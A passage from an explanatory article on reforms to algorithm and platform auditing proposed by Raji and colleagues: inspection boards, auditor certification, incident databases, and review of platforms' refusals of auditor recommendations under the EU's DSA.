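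Some evidence suggests that such boards work. In the studies that Raji and colleagues cite, inspections by the US board improved audit quality by driving weaker firms out of the market. Auditors whom the board could inspect also did better work than those it couldn't. Driving firms out would be riskier under the DSA, because losing one of three dominant firms could leave some platforms with hardly any choice of auditor.

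Certification could bring in new auditors. Raji and colleagues would open certification to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics and audit companies. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence, because licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Studies of licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers found mixed effects on quality. Standards also need to leave room for judgement, since very detailed rules can encourage auditors to tick boxes and miss unusual problems.

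An incident system would help most where reach is low or hard to count. If fifty hospitals use the same faulty program and each receives one complaint, each may treat its complaint as an isolated mistake. A national database would show fifty complaints about one product, but only if the hospitals told patients which program they used.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these reforms may depend on one another. Better access, for example, may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent. Even a strict, well-supervised auditor couldn't have made X follow FTI's recommendations, because a platform can reject an auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons. The Commission could announce that it will review every refusal within a fixed time, such as six months, and publish whether it accepts the platform's reasons.
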